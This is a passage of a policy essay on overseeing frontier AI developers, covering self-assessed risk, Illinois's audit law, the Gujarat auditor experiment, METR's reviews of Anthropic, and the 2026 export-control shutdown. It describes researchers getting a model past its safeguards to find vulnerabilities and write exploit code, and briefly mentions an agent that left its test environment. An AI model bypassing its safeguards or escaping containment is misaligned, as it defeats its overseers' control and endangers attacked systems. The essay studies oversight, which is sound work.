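Boeing's decision not to treat MCAS as significant also resembles OpenAI's decision that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. Each company's own classification spared it stricter requirements, although OpenAI published its reasoning and no one has shown that its conclusion was wrong.

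Congress's 2020 remedy, a duty to disclose specified information, could work for AI. SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers to the state but does not require them to report, and Boeing's authorized representatives stayed silent when they had no duty to speak. A statute could require a developer to submit every test result on a listed capability, including results it considers unimportant. The EU code already does part of this.

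The bank studies support Anthropic's argument that it has a motive not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold. They measured the bias that a similar incentive produced at many banks over several years, and found it even where supervisors had approved the banks' methods of assessing risk in advance. Honest staff at an AI company could produce the same bias by running the tests their model is likely to pass, or by resolving ambiguous results in favour of release.

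However, the methods that exposed the banks would not work for AI at present. Behn and colleagues could compare banks' estimates with actual defaults within a year, across many thousands of loans. No comparable outcome exists for a developer's estimate that a model is unlikely to help someone build a biological weapon. Even direct evidence can be unclear, as in Anthropic's long laboratory trial. Without a reliable measure, a regulator will struggle to distinguish a developer that understates its risk from one that is uncertain.

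The measurement problem also makes it hard to design an output floor for AI. The bank floor works because regulators have a standard, if crude, method to fall back on. The nearest equivalent for AI is the amount of computation used in training, which is a poor guide to what small models can do. A more practical floor would require every developer above a certain size to meet minimum standards of security, monitoring and outside testing, whatever its own assessment concluded. This would impose unnecessary costs on developers of safe models, as the bank floor does on careful lenders, but developers would gain less from a favourable assessment of their own models.

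The small number of frontier developers may make biased risk assessments harder to detect but close supervision easier. Researchers found the bias in banks' risk assessments by comparing several banks' estimates for the same borrower, but usually only one developer assesses a given frontier model before release. Outside evaluators could partly replace this comparison by running identical tests on several companies' models. A regulator could also assign a permanent team to each developer. The FAA's experience suggests that each team would need to be large, since 47 people were too few to oversee one manufacturer.

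AI also has no equivalent of aviation's long record of flights and crashes. Two similar MAX crashes within five months stood out because fatal accidents had become rare, and investigators could examine the wreckage and flight data. AI incidents are harder to count because outsiders mostly learn of them from the developers. The FAA could also ground every MAX in the country, but nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

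A long safe record can mislead regulators even when it is accurate. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that aviation's success had made Boeing and the FAA complacent and led them to equate compliance with safety. Regulators should trust a safe record even less in AI, because new models can do dangerous things that earlier models could not.

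## Independent audits: who chooses, pays and informs the auditor

Boeing paid the employees who certified its aircraft on the FAA's behalf. An outside auditor is employed elsewhere, but may still depend on the company it examines for its fee, its next contract and every document it reads. In 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers, and its law lets the developer choose the auditor.

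### What Illinois requires

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Much of the Act follows California's SB 53. It applies to the same large developers and, from January 2028, will also require them to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks.

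From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first becomes large enough, a developer must also hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the act's section on frameworks. That section also covers its reports on new models, its summaries of risk from internal use, and the truth of its public statements about catastrophic risk. If Congress passes a federal law with equally strict audits, a developer can comply through that law instead.

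The developer selects the auditor and may pay it, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment must not depend on the findings. The auditor must also have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. No state official approves the choice, and a developer that dislikes one year's report can hire a different auditor the next.

The auditor is entitled to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read these materials on company premises, restrict note-taking and forbid copies. A careful auditor could work under these conditions, but would find it hard to defend a finding if the developer disputed it and held the only copy of the evidence.

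The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviation and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of compliance have real authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions and must describe and justify them. If officials ask to see the report, the act entitles them only to a redacted version, so they would need another legal power, such as a subpoena, to read the full text.

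A bad report has no automatic consequence, and the developer does not have to follow its recommendations or withdraw a model. The attorney general can use the report as evidence that the developer broke its framework, which carries a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. The same maximums apply to failing to have an audit, so a developer that expected a damning report could skip the audit without risking a larger fine, although the omission would be hard to hide.

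The main weakness of the audit is that the auditor mostly checks a developer's conduct against rules the developer wrote, without testing whether those rules are adequate. A company that fully follows an undemanding framework deserves a clean report under the act. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor would have had to decide whether OpenAI's safeguard requirement applied to the model. The audit would not have covered whether the model was safe without the safeguards. A decision on whether the requirement applied would still have been useful, since the attorney general of California has never given his answer to that question.

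The ban on misleading statements slightly widens the audit, because the auditor must form a view of a risk to judge whether a company has misled the public about it. But the act exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and a developer that is uncertain about its own model will usually qualify for that exemption.

The Illinois act requires audits that follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the profession this describes does not exist. Accountants have such standards, but nobody has agreed on any for the safety of frontier models. Illinois has allowed about 18 months for a profession to form. That might be enough time to form one that can check documents, but it seems very short for one that can judge safeguards.

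### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether it matters who hires the auditor comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Plants there with a high potential to pollute had to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year and report to the state's pollution control board. The state certified the auditors, but each plant chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which the researchers worked with the board to test a different arrangement.

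The study moved a randomly chosen half of its 473 plants to the new system. Auditors were randomly assigned to these plants and received a flat fee from a central pool. Soon after an auditor's visit, a separate technical team repeated the same readings at a random sample of these plants. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The remaining plants hired and paid their auditors as before.

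Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (dust and soot), when the true figure was 59 percent. Their readings clustered just below the limit. Careless measurement would have scattered the readings on both sides of it, so the auditors were probably falsifying them to show that their clients complied.

Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly on the plants assigned to them than on the plants that had hired them. This matters for the design of audit laws because it means the state could not have solved the problem by finding more honest auditors.

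The plants' emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The worst polluters accounted for most of the fall. They had the most to fear from an accurate reading because the board could close a plant or cut off its electricity and water, and it tended to reserve those penalties for extreme cases. Accurate reports might have changed very little if the regulator had lacked these powers.

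The experiment introduced random assignment of auditors, central payment and back-checks together, so its results don't show how much each contributed. A legislature that adopted only one of them could not use the experiment to predict that measure's effect.

| Feature | Reformed system in Gujarat | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | Random assignment | Developer chooses |
| Source of the fee | Central pool | Developer |
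| Pay and findings | Flat fee, later a bonus for accuracy | Developer may not tie pay to the findings |
| Second measurement | Separate team repeats a random sample | None |
| Standard | Legal limits on pollution | Duties in the act, including the developer's own framework |
| Regulator's copy | Full report | Redacted report |

Like the Gujarat reform, the Illinois law separates the auditor's fee from the findings, but unlike the reform it does not reward accuracy. In most other respects, it resembles the system that the experiment discredited. Under that system, a plant did not need to promise its auditor a bonus for a clean report because it could hire a different auditor, and a frontier developer can do the same.

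There are good reasons to let the developer choose its auditor. An auditor of a frontier model may see information that foreign governments would like to steal, so a company has good reason to refuse one it doesn't know. Random assignment also needs a large pool of competent auditors, which Gujarat had and AI does not. American listed companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but since 2002 a national oversight board has inspected those auditors' work and can fine or bar them. Illinois set up no equivalent for auditors of AI developers.

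Central payment would be easier to add. The act already charges large developers a share of the state's cost of administering it, so the emergency management agency could collect audit fees the same way and pay the auditors itself. A second team could also back-check the developer's results by rerunning a random selection of its tests on the same model. This would catch misreported results but not badly chosen tests, which are the more likely fault in AI because no law sets a limit comparable to those on soot.

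### What METR could see at Anthropic

Illinois's first audits are more than a year away. For now, the most ambitious outside review of a frontier developer is a voluntary one, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic invited METR to examine how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. However, METR acknowledges on its website that developers give it free use of their models. It is unclear whether that would count as a financial interest in Illinois, because the act does not define the term.

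METR worked from Anthropic's data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's summary of its access, which included test scores for unreleased models, figures on training computation and efficiency, staff surveys, spending on AI agents, internal documents about research that AI had done on its own, and about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive and kept some subjects out of the interviews.

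This is much more than a system card offers. METR's view of the bottlenecks that might slow Anthropic's progress changed several times as more detailed information arrived, and METR still does not fully trust its current view. A reviewer who had seen less could have stopped at one of the earlier views and published it in good faith. METR also relied on two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring this acceleration. They collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on the work. An outsider probably could not have done the review without them, but their involvement meant that the company helped carry out its own review.

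METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. On an index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The public can check little of this. In return for access, METR let Anthropic redact any non-public information. Anthropic redacted a report of about 100 pages, removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on them. It used that right, and listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

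According to METR, Anthropic said it had cut confidential details that might help rivals move faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but thought the company was right to make them because the details were commercially sensitive and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

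The second reason is a good one, because METR was measuring a danger and a full account of its causes could have spread it. But the same deletions protected Anthropic's lead over its rivals in the month it sold shares to the public, and outsiders cannot tell which reason led to any particular deletion. Letting a public official read the whole report would remove much of the difficulty, because the official could test METR's reasoning without informing a competitor. thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena it. SB 315 would not help, since Illinois officials would receive the same redacted copy as everyone else.

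### METR's criticism of the August risk report

METR also reviewed part of the Risk Report that Anthropic published in August 2026 under its Responsible Scaling Policy, after reading both a private version and the public one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. Unlike Anthropic, it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

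Anthropic's public and private versions differed mainly in how much certainty they expressed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 for one leading indicator from the company's figures.

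A factor of two mattered because Anthropic's policy had set its threshold at two years of progress in one. The public sentence was defensible as a best guess, but it left out the doubt, which mattered more to a reader trying to judge whether the company was near its own limit. A check of compliance alone could have missed this, because Anthropic had published the report its policy required. METR noticed because it could compare the two texts. Anthropic declared the threshold met five days after METR published, but it was already preparing its own report on the subject, so METR's criticism may not have prompted the declaration.

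Anthropic does not seem to have punished METR for being critical. In May 2026, METR reviewed the company's February report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other faults, the report relied on a staff survey whose sample was too small and whose questions were too coarse. Anthropic gave METR deeper access afterwards. This is mild evidence against the worry that a developer will always drop a strict reviewer. But METR is the best-known evaluator in the field, so dropping it would have attracted attention, and a less well-known group could not count on that protection.

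Terms vary considerably between reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Still, when a company holds a veto, the public sees only the reviews the company allows.

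Anthropic has since offered some reviewers better terms, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except that they cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of its models. Anthropic can no longer veto their findings on risks, incidents and its practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can challenge these in public.

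Other evaluators start with narrower rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons and needs approval to publish. Anthropic has said it would consider widening SecureBio's access and publication rights after that review. Even if Anthropic is fair-minded, this gives SecureBio an incentive to please the company, like a Gujarati auditor hoping for next year's contract.

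Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that auditing is the right model yet. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. She therefore thinks outsiders should investigate open questions as scientists do, and publish as much of the evidence as they can. Publication would help competitors learn from one another's safety practices and help scientists outside the industry join the argument over standards. Readers could also judge evaluators' reasoning and see which evaluators were too friendly.

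Publication is thus an alternative to the back-check, in which the whole scientific community acts as the second team. But it works only on evidence the developer releases, and in November Anthropic withheld most of the important evidence. Cotra's argument is also a reason to expect little from Illinois's first audits. They may usefully catch a company that ignores its own framework, but they cannot supply the missing science.

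### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that governments supervise the reviewers and leave much of the detailed regulation to them. Gillian Hadfield is a scholar of law and economics. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so he has an interest in how governments regulate the company.

Under their proposal, a government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate. Private companies or nonprofits then apply for licences to act as regulators, and must persuade the government that their methods will achieve those outcomes. Every developer has to buy the services of a licensed regulator and obey its rules. The regulators compete for clients, while the government monitors their results and can suspend or revoke their licences.

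Hadfield and Clark argue that legislatures and public agencies lack the technical knowledge to turn public demands into workable rules for AI, and that self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable to voters. A private regulator could pay engineers well, which would ease the kind of staff shortage the FAA faced in overseeing Boeing. It would also profit from inventing a cheaper or more accurate test. Unlike Illinois's auditors, it would write the rules as well as check compliance, so it could tell a developer that its safeguards were inadequate.

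The obvious objection is that developers will choose the most lenient regulator. The usual cautionary example is credit rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they took fees from the banks whose securities they rated and gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later failed.

Hadfield and Clark would use licensing to stop regulators from attracting clients through leniency. Every regulator would have to achieve the outcomes the government has set, and one that let its clients fall short would lose its licence. If the government enforces this, regulators can compete only on how cheaply and how well they achieve those outcomes.

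The answer is right in principle, but it depends entirely on the government's ability to see when a regulator has failed. Gujarat's state-certified auditors misreported until someone else repeated their measurements. The government can count frequent, visible harms such as self-driving car crashes. For the worst risks from frontier models, it would have nothing to count until a catastrophe had happened. It would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which takes the expertise that the proposal was meant to make unnecessary.

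It could fall back on measures available now, such as how many harmful requests get past a model's safeguards, or how long a developer takes to notice that an agent has left its test environment. OpenAI would have done badly on the second measure in July, when Hugging Face discovered the break-in first. A public laboratory could repeat these measurements on a random sample of each regulator's clients and revoke licences based on the results. The measures are only proxies for catastrophic risk, and developers would learn to do well on them, but they would give the threat of revocation some force.

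As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and a certified developer could have used the certificate as a defence in lawsuits over harm. Developers may need such an incentive to seek certification if it is voluntary. But the incentive also makes a lenient certifier more valuable to them, and people harmed by a badly checked model could lose their claim for damages.

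The small size of the market is a further problem. The United States has five to ten frontier developers, so a private regulator might have two or three clients and would be reluctant to offend any of them. The government would also hesitate to close one of the few regulators available. Paying regulators from a common fund, as in Gujarat, would stop a developer from taking its fee elsewhere, but it would also remove much of the competition that Hadfield and Clark expected to improve the tests.

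## Anthropic and the US export-control letters: a government veto without published procedure

An audit under the Illinois act cannot stop a release, but the US government did so on 12 June 2026, when it made Anthropic switch off its two most capable models within hours. It acted under export-control law, which lets the Commerce Department regulate a single company by private letter, so the public learned little about the standard the government applied, its evidence, or the terms on which the models were restored.

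### An executive order that disclaimed licensing

Ten days earlier, on 2 June, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. Under it, a developer could ask whether a model it was building counted as a "covered frontier model", give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model early to "trusted partners", and help officials choose those partners. The public could therefore wait longer than 30 days. According to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Trump had dropped a plan for a 90-day window after industry leaders argued that it would slow American companies in their race with China.

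The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A developer therefore cannot work out for itself whether its model is one of them.

Section 3(c) states that the framework does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This protects developers less than it seems to, because it limits only what officials may do under that section of the order, not under powers that Congress gave them earlier. Under section 5(c), nobody can enforce the order against the government in court.

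About a week after the signing, officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models, to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI kept testing models internally.

### The shutdown and the partial release

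On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. The US government and the UK's AI Security Institute tested Fable's safeguards before the launch.

Researchers at Amazon then got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. *A warning from Amazon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to senior officials on 11 June. Amodei then argued in several calls with officials that the bypass was narrow. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing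 earlier about a national security threat. The White House adviser David Sacks said instead that officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused.

Anthropic received the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. the next day. In the letter, obtained by Bloomberg (2026), Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before it sent or transferred either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He gave no reasons. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

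Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. It allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The restrictions on Fable stayed in place, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

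OpenAI went through a milder version of the same process. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had given to the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had changed its plan for an open launch at the government's request, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The administration cleared the broad launch in early July.

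No publicly known law required OpenAI to agree. But it had just seen Anthropic lose two products in one evening, and an administration official had told Axios that any future model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the government before release. The Center for American Progress calls the result de facto licensing. In both of these releases the company did wait for an official's permission, but the term fits less well as a description of a settled system, because nobody outside the government and the participating companies knows which models need permission.

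### Why the legal basis was new

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the export rules, which cover goods, software and technology. BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies the company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

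Lutnick cited two powers, as lawyers at Mayer Brown explain in Mondaq. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The military-intelligence end-use rule lets it require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Before June, the department had never used either power to control customers' access to an AI model.

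To use export controls this way, the government had to treat the model itself as the controlled item. The Biden administration had put model weights on the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, argues that weights fit the law best because they are the actual technology. But customers never receive the weights. They send questions to Anthropic's servers and get answers back, so a control on weights would have affected only the foreign employees who had access to them.

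The department also had to treat that exchange as an export. Under US law, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country. But in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised companies that using software remotely was not an export if they transferred no technology or source code. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology does not by itself count as releasing it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

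The government turned a rule about particular countries' intelligence services into a ban on all foreigners worldwide. Mayer Brown's lawyers found that the models' hacking abilities gave a factual basis for concern about those services, but they found no precedent for so broad a restriction.

Commerce has two reasonable replies. The first is that wide access gives away some of the technology even if the weights are not transferred, because a foreign laboratory can put millions of questions to a model and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The second is that some answers may themselves be controlled technology. The export rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and Rozenshtein thinks this could include help with tools for a cyberattack. The first reply is hard to reconcile with the treatment of compiled software. Showing it to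 a foreigner is not an export under the same rule, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The second would justify controlling dangerous answers, but Lutnick's letter restricted all use of the models. The department's position therefore looks weak when applied to ordinary customers and much stronger when applied to staff who handle the weights.

### Notice, comment and judicial review

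A federal agency regulating an industry normally has to publish a proposed rule, take public comments and defend the final version in court. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the general statute that imposes those duties. An "is informed" letter also takes effect as soon as the company receives it.

The government's internal procedure was also limited. When a company applies for an export licence, the State, Defense and Energy departments review the application. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that "is informed" letters do not require these departments' formal approval and that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through an interagency review.

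Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House had asked Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June, in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the act prescribes for controls on emerging technologies, and if not, why it could skip that process. They also asked for the technical evidence, the criteria for lifting the restriction and who would decide. An ordinary rule-making would have put most of the answers on the public record before the restriction began.

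A court could still rule that the department had exceeded its powers. Legion LegalTech, a company with employees in Canada that had built its platform on Fable, asked a federal judge on 23 June to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026) and MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Its lawyers argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act. A week later Commerce lifted the controls. Legion then had little left to win, and a judge can dismiss such a case without deciding whether the order was lawful. Any short emergency order can expire before a court has examined it, leaving the government free to issue another.

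### What the veto achieved

Lutnick's letter worked in one evening. Anthropic could not treat breaking it as a business expense, because a wilful violation of the Export Control Reform Act can bring up to 20 years in prison. The letter also worked because Anthropic had kept the weights on its own servers and so could cut off access.

The order even reached internal deployment, but only for foreign employees. Anthropic's American staff could lawfully go on using both models.

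The gain in safety is harder to establish. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that its new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also refuses more harmless coding requests. But Anthropic also reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If so, the shutdown removed very little danger, while organisations that used Mythos to find flaws in their own systems lost access to it for two weeks.

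This account comes from Anthropic, which has the most to gain from it, and it omits a risk. A technique that extracts a minor answer from a very capable model might later extract worse ones that weaker models could not supply. Anthropic replies that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. Kessler told the House committee that the letter rested on the government's own risk evaluation, and when members asked who had done it, he pointed to CAISI. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That is hard to reconcile with an emergency order, unless CAISI reached its view later or officials relied on other evidence. Outsiders could not check, because CAISI had stopped publishing its assessments.

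The veto's larger effect may have been to get evidence from the developer. On 30 June Anthropic promised to give the government expanded early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards. It also promised staff and computing power for government testing, and quick warnings about serious bypasses. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but he did not elaborate. Outsiders cannot tell whether the published promises are the whole agreement, or whether the government would reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke them.

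### Who could influence the decision

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, supplies much of its computing power, resells its models to cloud customers and develops competing models. Some of those interests favoured a shutdown and others did not, since Amazon lost sales of Fable too. Politico's source said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, in which case the company was answering a question, not lobbying. Kessler denied that the decision was "based on a phone call" but would not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that other, unnamed companies had also warned the government.

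None of this meets Carpenter and Moss's test for regulatory capture, because there is no evidence that Amazon wanted the models withdrawn or that officials put its interest above the public's. But a rival that did want them withdrawn could have started the same process with a minor finding and a good contact in the White House, and nobody would have had to disclose its interest or ask an independent researcher to check the finding.

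The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic before the June order. In February Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon had designated the company a "supply chain risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Sacks denied that the dispute and the order were connected, and the request to OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence for his denial, since it shows that officials did not restrain only Anthropic. But Anthropic received an order rather than a request, and without stated reasons outsiders cannot test whether the dispute influenced that decision.

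Anthropic had influence too. It sent senior technical staff to Washington within days and negotiated daily. Customers had no such access. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using Fable when it became unavailable.

Anthropic is also drafting the missing standard with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would rate the severity of a bypass by how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. These criteria are sensible, and officials had published none. But if the government adopts them, the companies will have defined when the government may intervene against them.

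### The unpublished framework

The government finished the voluntary framework by the beginning of August and showed it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House on 4 August. Fortune (2026) reports that these companies agreed to it, but that smaller AI companies were unhappy that the administration would not publish it. According to Forlini (2026), only a select group of potential participants would know the details of the process. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or say that one took place.

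One apparent condition of the government's veto became public through the press. Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, citing Politico, reports that in September the White House's cyber office asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official called this the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic had not given the institute Mythos 5.1. The administration wanted time to protect American systems first, but the policy also delays or prevents a second government's test of the same model. Repeat measurement of this kind exposed the false readings in Gujarat.

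The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for the documents on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act. The government soon released 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, thought they revealed very little. On 30 October the cyber office withheld another 30 records in full. One is a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

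The office cited exemptions for classified information, material that another statute protects, and privileged internal communications. The classification exemption may be justified for the cyber tests, but the privilege exemption is harder to defend for a framework that officials had shown in draft to the companies it would govern.

On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord, which is public but has much less force than the export-control letters. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord calls for companies that train and deploy frontier models to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies'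 "self-policing", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

The accord creates no legal duty and sets no deadline, though its signatories said it might "make sense to codify these steps" later. *Incumbent Advantage*, from the commentary blog AI Central, argues that the accord is regulatory capture, because large companies already do most of what it calls for and smaller ones would have to pay to catch up. That objection would matter if Congress copied the text for developers of every size. But the accord imposes nothing on smaller companies, and Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly asked for stricter rules than the ones they signed.

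### Speed and secrecy against a public process

Officials had a serious case for acting. If a bypass lets people use a public model to attack computer systems, each day of access increases the danger, and a public notice would tell attackers what to try. According to Nolan, White House officials described the order as a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate. Théodore Christakis, a law professor, accepts in *The Anthropic episode* that there may have been a legitimate security concern, but leaves open whether the response was proportionate. Even the Center for American Progress, a critic of the administration, concedes that another administration might have done much the same.

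In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, warns that controls that are too strict cut American companies' revenue and push buyers towards foreign alternatives, as happened with night-vision equipment, satellites and encryption. He doubts that a technical fix can settle the matter, because no fix is permanent, but he offers no clearly better choice.

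Many critics of the June letter want the government to have a veto. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, two days before the letter arrived Amodei had called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and a government power to block dangerous deployments. He objected that the letter followed no process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and define a process. The Center for American Progress would allow temporary restrictions if the government had to disclose them, courts could review them and Congress could override them. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, stresses proportionate remedies because the government has few options between inaction and a shutdown. Several bills now before Congress would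 write a release gate into law.

The R Street Institute objects to the power itself as well as to the way Lutnick used it. It argues that every model has flaws that need patching, so a power to withdraw a model whenever somebody reports a flaw would threaten every developer, and a future administration could use it against any company it disliked. This objection is strong against a power with no threshold, but weaker against a statute that required evidence of a serious danger, because officials could not then act on an ordinary software bug.

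Speed and publicity also conflict less than the defence suggests. Congress could let an official suspend a model immediately but require the official to give the developer written reasons and the evidence within a few days. The suspension would lapse unless a judge or an independent panel confirmed it, and a judge could examine sensitive details in private. Lutnick's first letter contained no reasons even for Anthropic, which had to infer the government's concern from phone calls and a report it believed was the basis. The need to keep details from attackers cannot explain this omission, because Anthropic was the only party able to fix the flaw.

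### Why criteria and reasons matter to the public

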